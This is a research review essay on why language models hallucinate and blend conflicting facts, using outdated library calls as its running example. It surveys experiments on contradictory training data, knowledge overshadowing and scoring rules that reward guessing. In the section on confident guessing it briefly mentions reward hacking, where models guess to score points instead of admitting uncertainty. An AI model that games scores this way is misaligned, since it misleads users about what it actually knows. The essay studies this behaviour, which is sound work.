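The clearest demonstration that a model can mix things that are separate in its training data comes from image diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Aithal, Maini and colleagues show in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) that these models sometimes generate samples that fall between two modes (separate clusters) of their training data.

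Their simplest experiment used single numbers instead of images. They drew 50,000 training numbers from three narrow bell curves of equal weight, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it almost never occurs. They then drew 100 million numbers from the trained model, and some fell in the gaps between the curves. Fewer did so when the model was trained on more data. When the researchers moved the third centre from 3 to 4, fewer samples fell in the wider gap between 2 and 4 than in the gap between 1 and 2. In two dimensions, with 25 clusters on a grid, the model filled only the gaps between nearest neighbours.

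At each step, the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which the data become more probable. The true score points towards 1 just below 1.5 and towards 2 just above it, so it jumps abruptly at the midpoint. The network learned a smoothed version of this jump, which guides samples only weakly near the midpoint, and some get stuck there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with the true score, the in-between samples disappeared. This matches the argument about perfect learners, since the mixing came from the smooth approximation to the exact solution. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026), a later study of the same kind of grid, confirms that interpolation is a primary source of such errors and finds that their frequency also depends on the procedure for removing noise.

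The result may not carry over to text, because tokens, unlike numbers, have no values in between. A language model has to write either `ChatCompletion` or `chat`, and it can go from a high probability for one to a high probability for the other without producing a mixture of the two. Smoothing could still matter less directly. The network inside a language model also computes a smooth function, so a small cue that should move all the probability from one version to the other might move only part of it. That would be weak coupling, but this explanation is a conjecture.

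In another of their experiments, the errors look more like hybrid code. The training images had three columns, which could contain one triangle, one square and one pentagon respectively, so no image had two of the same shape. About 5% of the generated images contained a repeated shape. Each shape was intact but the combination was new, as when `client.ChatCompletion` combines the old name with the new client. Aithal and colleagues attribute this to interpolation between the network's internal representations. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of those representations, and such maps can distort distances.

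Mixing isn't always an error in image models either. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites work in which researchers steered a model to combine attributes in ways absent from its training data.

*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on images of text. Diffusion models can draw each symbol correctly but still combine the symbols into nonsense, which the paper attributes to a bias towards generating each part from local information. If hybrids in code arise the same way, the model is failing to coordinate parts that are each correct, rather than averaging two versions.

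## What happens when models are trained on contradictory facts

A commercial model's mistakes don't show whether contradictory training data caused them, so researchers write contradictions into the training text themselves and check which answer the model gives. The experiments described here use mathematics problems or short facts, often about invented people, rather than code, and their largest models are small by current standards. They show fairly clearly which of two conflicting answers a model will favour, but they provide much less evidence about answers that blend the two.

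### One correct solution and one wrong one

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers from scratch on text containing a correct and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. One problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15, while the wrong one has an error in the last step and ends with 2x + 11. The text does not mark either solution as right or wrong.

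This corpus had two main versions. In one, the wrong solutions contain random errors. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which would turn the answer above into 2x + 5.

The obvious test is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of the wrong solution in the corpus, and to count how often the correct one wins. This measure, pair accuracy, is misleading when errors vary. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong and that a wrong solution can contain any of ten slips. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each slip 5%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the model gives truth and error equal weight. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could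 have produced:

share = P(correct) / [ P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ) ]

A model that reproduces the proportions in its training data scores 50% on this measure, regardless of how many different wrong solutions a problem has. Problems in the main corpus had an average of 12 possible wrong solutions.

Models with 86 million parameters (weights) scored 59.0% against random errors, so they favoured the correct solution only modestly. Training on a second corpus, in which each problem has only one solution and half of the solutions are wrong, gave almost the same score, 59.4%. Larger models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored between 54.5% and 56.8% on problems they had not seen in training. A model with no preference would score at most 51.3% on that test.

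The advantage disappeared when the false answers followed one consistent rule. The 86-million-parameter models scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov counted only problems whose two solutions were equally long, since shorter text tends to be more probable. The larger models scored between 49.3% and 50.7%. The result was similar for ordinary prose. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo, and trained models on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs. The models assigned the true paragraph a higher probability in 46 to 49% of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each paragraph has only one false form.

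The current version of the paper withdraws Krestnikov's earlier claim that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, since one set of rules covers all correct answers. The main evidence was that pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when the corpus used two false rules instead of one. On the same models, the share hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Pair accuracy rose because the two wrong solutions split the probability of error, which made each one easier to beat. Krestnikov also no longer claims that models of every size prefer correct answers. On the main corpus, the preference appears only at 86 million parameters.

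### Why an old library version resembles a consistent rule

Someone who writes a chat program for version 0.28.1 of OpenAI's library will normally call `openai.ChatCompletion.create`. The call follows from the task and the version, so a model can learn it as easily as the new call. Old code is like the false rule in Krestnikov's corpus in this way, while a typing error or a wrong date, like those in Wikipedia, is closer to a random error. If the results carry over, training will slightly weaken a model's tendency to repeat scattered mistakes, but it won't remove what the model learned about an old version of a library.

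The outcome then depends on how often each rule appears. Krestnikov varied the proportions of correct and consistently wrong solutions in the second corpus, using only the smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, these models found the false solution more probable in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs with 70% false solutions, and 90% with 80%. These results are shares of pairs, not the probabilities the models assigned. A model that matched the 60% mixture exactly would give every false solution a probability of 60%, and so would prefer the false solution in every pair. The small models followed the majority, but not reliably. In code, following an outdated majority would produce outdated answers rather than hybrids, as in the mixture model of two library versions.

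Another experiment supports the idea that predictable errors survive better. Krestnikov kept the same set of possible wrong answers and changed only how the corpus picked one for each problem. With a random pick, the larger models gave the correct answer a share of 54.5 to 56.8%. The share fell to 48 to 49% when the pick depended on two or three digits of the problem, and to between 43 and 45% when it depended on a single visible digit, which a model can learn. The models still assigned the correct answer a higher probability than the particular wrong answer in the corpus, and the low share may partly reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic.

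The analogy with libraries has two weaknesses. Krestnikov's problems contain no clue about which kind of solution will follow, whereas an import line in a program can show which version it uses. The main result also had an exception. One false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct, and the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct answer a 55.6% share against it. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Old tutorials often follow a similar pattern, with a few outdated calls among many lines that are still valid, so models may favour current code slightly more than the main result implies.

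### Probability on answers absent from the data

The paper also contains indirect evidence about new wrong answers. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 77.6% when Krestnikov counted only the one wrong solution in the corpus for each problem, and 59.0% when every possible wrong solution was included. The difference must come from wrong solutions that were not in the corpus for that problem.

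By a rough calculation, about a quarter of the scored probability lies on errors that the model never saw for that problem. The correct solution has 59% of it, and the wrong solution in the corpus has 59% × 22.4 / 77.6, or about 17%, which leaves 24%. The same calculation for the smaller models gives the other rows of this table.

| Parameters | Correct solution | Wrong solution in the corpus | Wrong solutions never seen for that problem |
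|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 19% | 10% | 72% |
| 12 million | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| 26 million | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| 86 million | 59% | 17% | 24% |

These figures are only inferred from averages. The two shares cover slightly different sets of problems, and combining average ratios this way is inexact.

Models might also give some probability to such errors without contradictions in their data. To measure this, Krestnikov trained models on an arithmetic corpus with no wrong solutions. The smallest models still put 36% of the scored probability on wrong answers, so much of the top row in the table may reflect poor arithmetic. The figure fell to 3% at 26 million parameters and 0.3% at 86 million, which suggests the contradictory data caused most of the 24%.

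The comparison is imperfect because this check used different problems and a different set of possible errors. On problems not seen in training, 86-million-parameter models trained on text without errors put between 9% and 19% of the probability on wrong answers. The 24% comes from problems that were in the training text, so the 0.3% is probably the better comparison, but some of the 24% could still be ordinary inaccuracy.

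The likely explanation is that the models learned what kinds of mistakes occur without memorising which mistake went with which problem, so they also gave more probability to similar mistakes on problems where they had never seen them. Contradictory data can therefore make a model more likely to produce a wrong answer that no source contained. But such an answer is closer to an invented symbol than to a hybrid, because it doesn't have to combine parts of the two solutions in the training text.

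It also arose from random errors. Old library versions resemble the consistent rule, and in that condition Krestnikov scored only one wrong solution for each problem, so the scoring could not detect a mixture. A true hybrid, which would apply the false rule in one step and the correct rule in the next, would not count as either the correct solution or the wrong one.

Krestnikov also had the models write their own solutions, always choosing the most likely token. At 86 million parameters, 52.8% of the final answers were correct after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the consistent rule. Software checked each answer, but the paper doesn't sort the wrong ones by type. Some of them must have other causes, because the models never got a multi-step arithmetic problem right. Researchers could probably still use the saved models to count how many solutions followed the false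 rule throughout and how many switched between rules.

### Style, source and proportion

Features other than frequency can also affect which of two conflicting texts a model favours. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies of each, with the same name but different dates and places of birth, universities, subjects studied and employers. The two biographies also differed in style. They then fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model, LLaMA-2-7B, on both sets of biographies. To see which version the model favoured, they compared the probabilities it assigned to short, plain statements of the conflicting facts.

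The model favoured facts from newspaper-style biographies over those from novel-style ones in 63.9% of comparisons, and over those in the style of social media posts in 60.7%. It favoured facts from correctly spelled text over those from poorly spelled text in 59.5%. The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so a match between training and test styles doesn't fully explain it. Within one family of models, the larger ones favoured the newspaper style over social media more strongly.

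Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they began each biography with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, they added biographies that mostly agreed with one group. The model then favoured that group for other people too, even though the training data contained only one biography of them from each group. It could even learn to favour issues of a newspaper with volume numbers below 1,000 over later issues of the same newspaper. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference.

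The same method could undo the model's preference for formal, newspaper-style text. With equal support for newspapers and novels, the model favoured neither, and when nine out of ten supporting texts agreed with the novels, it favoured the novels.

This could matter for library versions, though the experiment didn't test them. Just after a major release, the new manual disagrees with most of what is online about the library. A model that had learned to discount minority claims might then give the manual too little weight, even though it is formal and correct. But official documentation may generally agree with other sources on other subjects, which would lead the model to give it more weight.

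The position of the source label also mattered. The model's internal representations grouped newspapers from the same side together when the newspaper's name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end. A language model processes text from left to right, so a label at the end can't influence how it predicts the text before it. The same should apply to a version number at the bottom of a tutorial.

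A model's existing knowledge also affects the outcome. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) further trained Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on text about 52 facts. They varied the share of passages that gave a plausible false answer, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for the object that hockey players hit. When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. This rose to 27 to 33% when half the passages were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

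After training on an even mixture, the Qwen models therefore preferred the false answer well under half the time, whereas Krestnikov's models showed no preference between the correct solution and the consistent rule. One plausible reason is that the Qwen models had already learned the true answers, while Krestnikov's models were trained from scratch. When developers update a model with newer documentation, the answer it has already learned is the outdated one, and a modest amount of new text may not displace it. Churina and colleagues also found that the models' preferences often changed abruptly after long periods of stability.

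### Two answers in one network

*Where Knowledge Collides* examines what happens inside a model that has learned two conflicting answers. The researchers invented 2,000 people, wrote one biography for each, and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. They further trained four models, with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, on these biographies, and trained a comparison copy of each model without the second biographies.

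After training, the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. For the person's university or employer, GPT-2 XL assigned an average of 43% to the original answer and 41% to the contradictory one. The other three models were about as evenly split. When the researchers phrased the question in five ways, GPT-2 XL gave each answer at least once for 49% of the people, and the other models did so for 65 to 69%. These inconsistent answers fit the usual definition of intra-memory conflict, and here the contradictory training data caused them.

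The researchers used the logit lens to find where the conflict appears. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers and converts the last layer's output into token probabilities. The logit lens applies this conversion to earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens each have a 50% probability.

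In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell at the same rate in both copies through the middle layers. From layer 40 onward, it kept falling towards 0 in the comparison copy but rose towards 1 in the copy with contradictory biographies. The other models showed a similar pattern near their last layers. The researchers interpret this as one answer emerging early and the competing one only at the end. But the logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so the conflict might begin sooner than it appears. Churina and colleagues also found that false training text had its strongest effects in late layers.

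The logit lens shows where uncertainty appears but doesn't prove that those layers determine the answer. To test this, the researchers used activation patching, which involves copying internal values from one run of a network into another and checking whether the output changes. In cases where the model gave the contradictory answer, they copied in values from the comparison model, which had learned only the original answer. Replacing the output of the attention component in the single most effective layer switched the answer in 21 to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The most effective layers were all near the end of the network.

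Intervening on attention heads worked better. These are small units within a layer that carry information from one part of the text to another. When the researchers took the 30 heads that contributed most to the original answer and multiplied their output by five, the answer switched in 84 to 99% of cases. They also searched for heads that handle conflicts in general, but found none with a large effect. They suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve each answer and that the stronger signal determines which one the model gives. The arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues also suggested that the model selects between two answers.

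All of these interventions were less effective when the researchers trained the models on 2,000 passages about real people, places and events, half of them with a contradiction. Patching the best layer switched only 14 to 43% of answers, and amplifying heads switched 48 to 78%. The researchers also found fewer heads that supported only one of the two answers. Real names had already appeared in the models' original training data, in combinations that nobody controlled. The two versions of a real library share many names and most of their purpose, so a model may not store them as separately as it stores two invented universities.

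The real subjects came from a dataset that Marjanović, Yu and colleagues present in *DYNAMICQA* (2024). It has 2,500 questions about facts that don't change, 2,495 about facts that do, and 694 about disputed facts. They identified changing facts by the number of edits to a Wikidata entry, and disputed facts by Wikipedia edits that other users had reversed. If conflicting sources make models uncertain, answers about changing and disputed facts should vary more. To measure this variation, they asked three chat models each question ten times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and computed semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers differ more in meaning.

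| Kind of fact | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging | 17.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Changing | 17.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Disputed | 19.0 | 12.4 | 10.4 |

The differences are small and not all in the same direction. Llama-2's answers varied slightly less on changing facts than on unchanging ones, and Qwen2's were no less consistent on disputed facts. The models correctly answered only 7 to 13% of the questions about unchanging and changing facts, so much of their uncertainty was probably due to missing knowledge. Marjanović and colleagues conclude from their wider results, which include prompts that contradict a model's memory, that changing facts cause more internal conflict. But they acknowledge that semantic entropy can also reflect other things, such as words that often occur together. And because they didn't control the training data, even a clear difference would not have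 shown that contradictory sources caused it.

### Hybrids, or a choice between two answers

Most of these tests could not have detected a hybrid, because they compared only the two answers in the training text. The facts also leave little room for mixing, since there is usually no answer halfway between, for example, two universities.

Churina and colleagues counted outputs that matched neither answer as a separate category, which contained about 25 to 35% of outputs at every proportion of false text. If contradictory passages often led models to give a third answer, this share should have been clearly highest when true and false passages were evenly mixed, but it was not. This is only weak evidence against blending, because the category also includes outputs with no clear answer, and training on false passages sometimes made the models ignore the requested format.

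The probabilities in *Where Knowledge Collides* also suggest that the models did not shift towards a third answer. After training on contradictory biographies, they put between 15 and 31% of their probability on tokens other than the two stored answers. The comparison copies put 34 to 40% on tokens other than their single answer. The second answer's probability therefore came mostly from the original answer and from unrelated tokens. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people with two biographies also appeared more often in the training text.

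In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on altered versions of 2,000 real facts, then asked about each fact in ten ways. For facts the model already knew, it gave both the original and the altered answer in 37.2% of cases, only the altered one in 29.1%, only the original in 12.2%, and neither in 21.4%. The last group could include new answers caused by the conflict, but Wu and colleagues don't report what the answers were. The training method could also make the model forget other facts, so some of these answers may be due to forgetting rather than the conflict.

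Li and colleagues' results contain the best evidence of mixing, though they don't discuss it. When newspaper-style and novel-style biographies conflicted, the model favoured the date of birth in the newspaper version for 80.1% of the people, but the employer in that version for only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same people, as they appear to, then the model favoured the newspaper version's date of birth and the novel version's employer for at least 25% of them. If the model's choices for the five attributes were independent, all five would come from the same biography for only about 11% of the people.

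A profile assembled from these answers would often describe a person who appears in neither biography, like hybrid code that fits neither version of a library. But Li and colleagues tested each attribute in a separate sentence. In a full biography, the date already written could help the model choose the matching employer, just as an earlier call can help a coding model choose the matching version. Their results show that a model's preferences can differ between attributes, but not how often it would mix the two biographies in a full one.

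*Where Knowledge Collides* came close to testing this. In one of its examples, Niels Cavalli studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and finance at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. A model that wrote that he studied finance at Ukopnwm would clearly have mixed the two biographies. But for the invented people, the researchers scored only the first token of the conflicting name, so they would have counted this sentence as correct recall of the original biography. Scoring the subject too, in text that the model writes itself, would show how often it mixes them.

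## Blended answers that arise from correct data

Contradictory sources may not be needed to explain blended answers, because models also combine true statements into false ones after training on text without errors or contradictions. One proposed reason is that models recall frequent facts in place of similar but rarer ones. Another is that models guess when a fact was too rare to learn. If these causes account for most hybrid code, removing contradictions from the training data would help very little.

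### Knowledge overshadowing

When asked for a "famous singer in North Korea", a language model named Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) uses this example to illustrate knowledge overshadowing, in which frequent knowledge tends to displace rarer knowledge that is phrased similarly. "North Korea" is so closely tied to Kim that the word "singer" hardly affects the answer. This can happen even if no source ever called Kim a singer.

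The team had described the effect a year earlier in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They tested OLMo-7B because its training data is public, so they could count how often each combination of words occurred in it. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein. In the training data, affirmative statements of this kind outnumbered negative ones by 11,365 to 7,265. The model also included men in a list of female AI scientists, but this example is weaker because the count for female AI scientists was zero, which looks more like missing data.

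Their controlled experiments use two sets of statements that share most of their tokens. The frequent set has m statements, each with a distinguishing token a and the answer A. The rare set has n statements, with a distinguishing token b and the answer B. For example, "Happy New" is followed by "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" by "Day". A model in which the frequent phrase overshadows the rare one would write "Happy Groundhog Year". To measure this, Zhang and colleagues compute a relative hallucination rate:

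R = HR / RR

RR is how often the model correctly gives answer A when the prompt contains a. HR is how often it wrongly gives answer A when the prompt contains b. If R is 0, the model never gives the frequent answer to the rare prompt. If R is 1, it gives the frequent answer equally often for both prompts, so the distinguishing token makes no difference.

For the 2025 paper, they trained models from scratch on random token sequences, with ratios of frequent to rare statements from 2:1 to 100:1. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio:

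R(P) = α log(P / P_c), where P = m/n

α and P_c are constants estimated from the results, so each tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same amount to R. The researchers found laws of the same form for model size and for relative length, which is the total number of shared and distinguishing tokens divided by the number of distinguishing tokens. In the request for a North Korean singer, they count "singer" as one token out of seven, so the relative length is 7.

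The 2024 paper reports rates for existing models fine-tuned on similar random sequences.

| Ratio of frequent to rare | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 78.5% | 46.6% |
| 25:1 | 86.2% | 74.2% |
| 50:1 | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| 100:1 | 100.0% | 95.8% |

A straight line through the first and last Llama figures would give 87% and 94% for the middle two, which is fairly close. The same method fits Pythia-160M less well, giving 66% and 81%. The law also has to fail at high ratios, because R can't exceed 100%.

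Rates were lower when the training data consisted of ordinary sentences about invented events. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B when an event took place, and its rate was 45.7% at 10:1 and 70.5% at 100:1. In 2025, they used the law from the random sequences to predict the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language, and the predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the measured rate.

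Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as over-generalisation, in which the model learns a pattern from frequent statements and applies it too widely. In support, they found that stronger weight decay, a training setting that normally helps networks generalise, also raised the hallucination rate. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) give a similar account in *PretrainRL*. If a training set contains 1,000 statements that Brand A shoes are red for every one that Brand B shoes are blue, a model can learn to continue "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. This shortcut is wrong in only one case out of 1,001, so ordinary training does little to correct it.

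### Recovering the displaced answer

Zhang and colleagues also propose a decoding method, CoDA, which changes how a system picks tokens and needs no further training. It first hides words in the prompt one at a time and checks how the model's predictions change. If hiding "African" in a question about a famous African machine-learning researcher makes little difference, the rest of the question has probably overshadowed that word. CoDA then scores each candidate token y by

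log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the word hidden)

This favours tokens that depend on the hidden word. Suppose a coding model gives the old call a probability of 0.7 and the new one 0.3 when the prompt names the new version, but 0.9 and 0.1 when the version is hidden. Greedy decoding would choose the old call. CoDA would choose the new one, because naming the version triples the new call's probability and slightly lowers the old call's.

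On part of the team's own overshadowing test, CoDA raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. With Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 41.9% on a test that asks for familiar proverbs with unusual endings, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on questions where the prompt contradicts the model's memory. These gains suggest that the overshadowed word often influences the model's predictions, but too weakly to change the answer. Even with CoDA, more than half of the answers on each of the three tests were wrong.

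### What overshadowing would mean for library versions

The overshadowing experiments didn't involve libraries, so applying their results to library versions is an inference. Suppose a programmer writes a 40-token request in which four tokens name the version, so the relative length is 10. If old code for the task is 25 times as common as new code, the law suggests that the model will often write the old call despite the named version. Adding a few lines of code in the style of the new version should help, because they lengthen the distinguishing part of the prompt.

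Sometimes the newer version is the more common one. In the open-source code that *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* examined, replacement functions were about twice as common as deprecated ones. Where that is true, overshadowing would mainly harm people who maintain old programs.

In either case, the model would most likely write a complete program for the wrong version rather than a hybrid. As with greedy decoding, it could still write a hybrid if the most common version differed from one function to the next. This could happen even if every training file stated its version, so that no two files contradicted each other.

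### Whether larger models overshadow more

Zhang and colleagues report that common knowledge overshadows rare knowledge more in larger models. This would be a problem if it held for current coding models, but their evidence is mixed. The 2024 paper compares five sizes of Pythia, a family of models with the same design and training data. Averaged over the four ratios, the rate of overshadowing was 77.3% at 160 million parameters, between 78.4% and 78.7% for the three middle sizes, and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. At 100:1, however, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest. The models in the 2025 paper had up to 13 billion parameters but trained on fewer than 20 million tokens, whereas commercial models of that size usually train on trillions.

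Cipollone and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models were more accurate than smaller ones on both evolving and stable APIs, but a gap in accuracy between the two kinds of API remained.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar benefit of size for facts. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers against publication databases. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, quality followed

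quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is now the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters gains about as much as it would from a topic with 1,600 times as many works. Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion one.

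Smith and colleagues didn't control the training data, and they note that newer models may differ in data quality as well as size. Recalling a reference is different from choosing between two similar statements at a fixed ratio, so their results don't directly refute the law. Still, the results make it unlikely that a larger model would generally be worse at remembering a rare version of a library.

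Larger models may still get details wrong. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that hallucinations suggesting a model didn't recognise the subject fell from a rate of 54.75% in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% in larger commercial ones, but errors in specific facts about the subject fell less. A coding model with the same weakness might be accurate about a library in general but wrong about which parameters changed in a given version.

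### Why error-free data can still produce errors

Overshadowing requires a frequent competitor, but a model can also make errors about facts that have none. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang present a general argument for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They begin with a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. The test contains equal shares of valid statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen plausible errors. Any language model can perform this task by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. They prove that

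error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training distribution at the threshold. Pretraining normally makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that can't tell valid statements from errors will therefore also write errors, even if its training data contained none.

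Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and Vempala showed in 2024 that the error rate on these facts after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning draws on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen once to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. The model can only guess on new items. The 2025 version of the proof also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". Its lower bound on the error rate is reduced by about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 points for 100 million, so the 20% figure is realistic only for large training sets.

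Most names in a library follow patterns, so this bound doesn't apply to them directly. It is more relevant to irregular names such as `client.images.generate()`. A model that had rarely seen this name might guess `client.images.create()`, which follows the usual pattern. Such guesses seem to be common. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models respond to nonexistent concepts in much the same way as rare ones.

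Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors from models that are too simple for the task. For example, the training data might contain two correct and equally common sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind." An old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two must choose between "her" and "his" based only on "out of." It will be wrong at least half the time, and its errors will combine the beginning of one sentence with the ending of the other. Modern models use far more context, but giving too much weight to nearby text could have a similar effect.

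### Why models guess confidently

Developers could avoid these errors by training a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. On most of them, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to software pass a set of tests. On such a test, a hybrid that crashes scores no worse than an admission that the model doesn't know the library version.

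They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would score an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should not answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports the general idea. It found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

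*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't measure the two separately. The reward for guessing explains only why a model answers at all. What the model has learned determines whether it writes an old call, a hybrid or an invented name.

### Experiments that separate the causes

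In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested how much a model's design matters when the training data is the same. They compared five sizes of Pythia, a transformer, with similar sizes of Mamba, which processes text without attention. On 200 obscure questions, the largest model of each type answered three correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182. This suggests that design mattered little when the models lacked the knowledge, though the scores were so low that the test could have missed a small difference.

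The design mattered more when the prompt contained a falsehood, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The largest Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and the matching Mamba in 566. The difference was much larger at 1.4 billion parameters, where Pythia repeated it in 648 cases and Mamba in 186. But the models were told to answer only from the text, so repeating the falsehood was arguably following instructions. And because the falsehoods were in the prompt, the result doesn't show how either design handles contradictions in its training data.

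In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with further errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much. When asked directly, the models gave the right answer in only two of the 111 cases, so most of the original errors came from missing knowledge.

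Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found many errors that missing knowledge doesn't explain. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. A model had to choose between the two names, and separate questions tested whether it knew the relevant fact about each scientist. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The model had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the errors, and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%.

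More reasoning greatly reduced some models' error rates, from 23.9% to 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt contained both scientists' profiles, no model's error rate was above 3.4%. So models can learn the right facts and still fail to apply them. A coding model that has learned both versions of a library might fail in the same way.

However, Hu and colleagues' results don't fit a simple rule that models give the more frequent answer. They estimated each scientist's fame from the length, views and links of their Wikipedia page. All eight combinations made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in these cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from strong associations between particular people and facts, rather than from fame in general. They couldn't measure these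 associations directly because they couldn't examine the models' training data. For a library, the equivalent would be how often a particular call appears with a particular task.

An experiment in *PretrainRL* supports the idea that wrong answers crowd out right ones. On questions about people, places and works, Qwen3-4B's first choice was right 13% of the time, but the right answer was among its leading candidates 32% of the time. Further training on correct facts raised first-choice accuracy to 30%. When Liu and colleagues also trained the model to give less probability to its most likely wrong answers, accuracy rose to 38%. The experiment doesn't establish why the wrong answers were so probable, since the same training would presumably also help if contradictory sources had caused them.

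### How to tell rarity from contradiction

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists contradictory sources, outdated facts and rarely mentioned facts as separate causes of hallucination. They often occur together in real training data, because material on a new version of a library is rare at first and conflicts with older material. To separate their effects, researchers could invent a library with two versions, train models from scratch on different mixtures of code for it, and ask the models for programs that use the new version. Each prompt would begin with a line of code that exists only in the new version, so that even models trained without version tags could recognise which version was wanted.

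The explanations then make different predictions.

| Change to the training data | If rarity is the cause | If overshadowing is the cause | If contradiction is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples of both versions, in the same ratio | Fewer errors | Little change | Little change |
| Remove the old version, keep the same number of new examples | Little change | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |
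| Add a version tag to every file | Little change | Errors remain if one version is much more common | Fewer errors |

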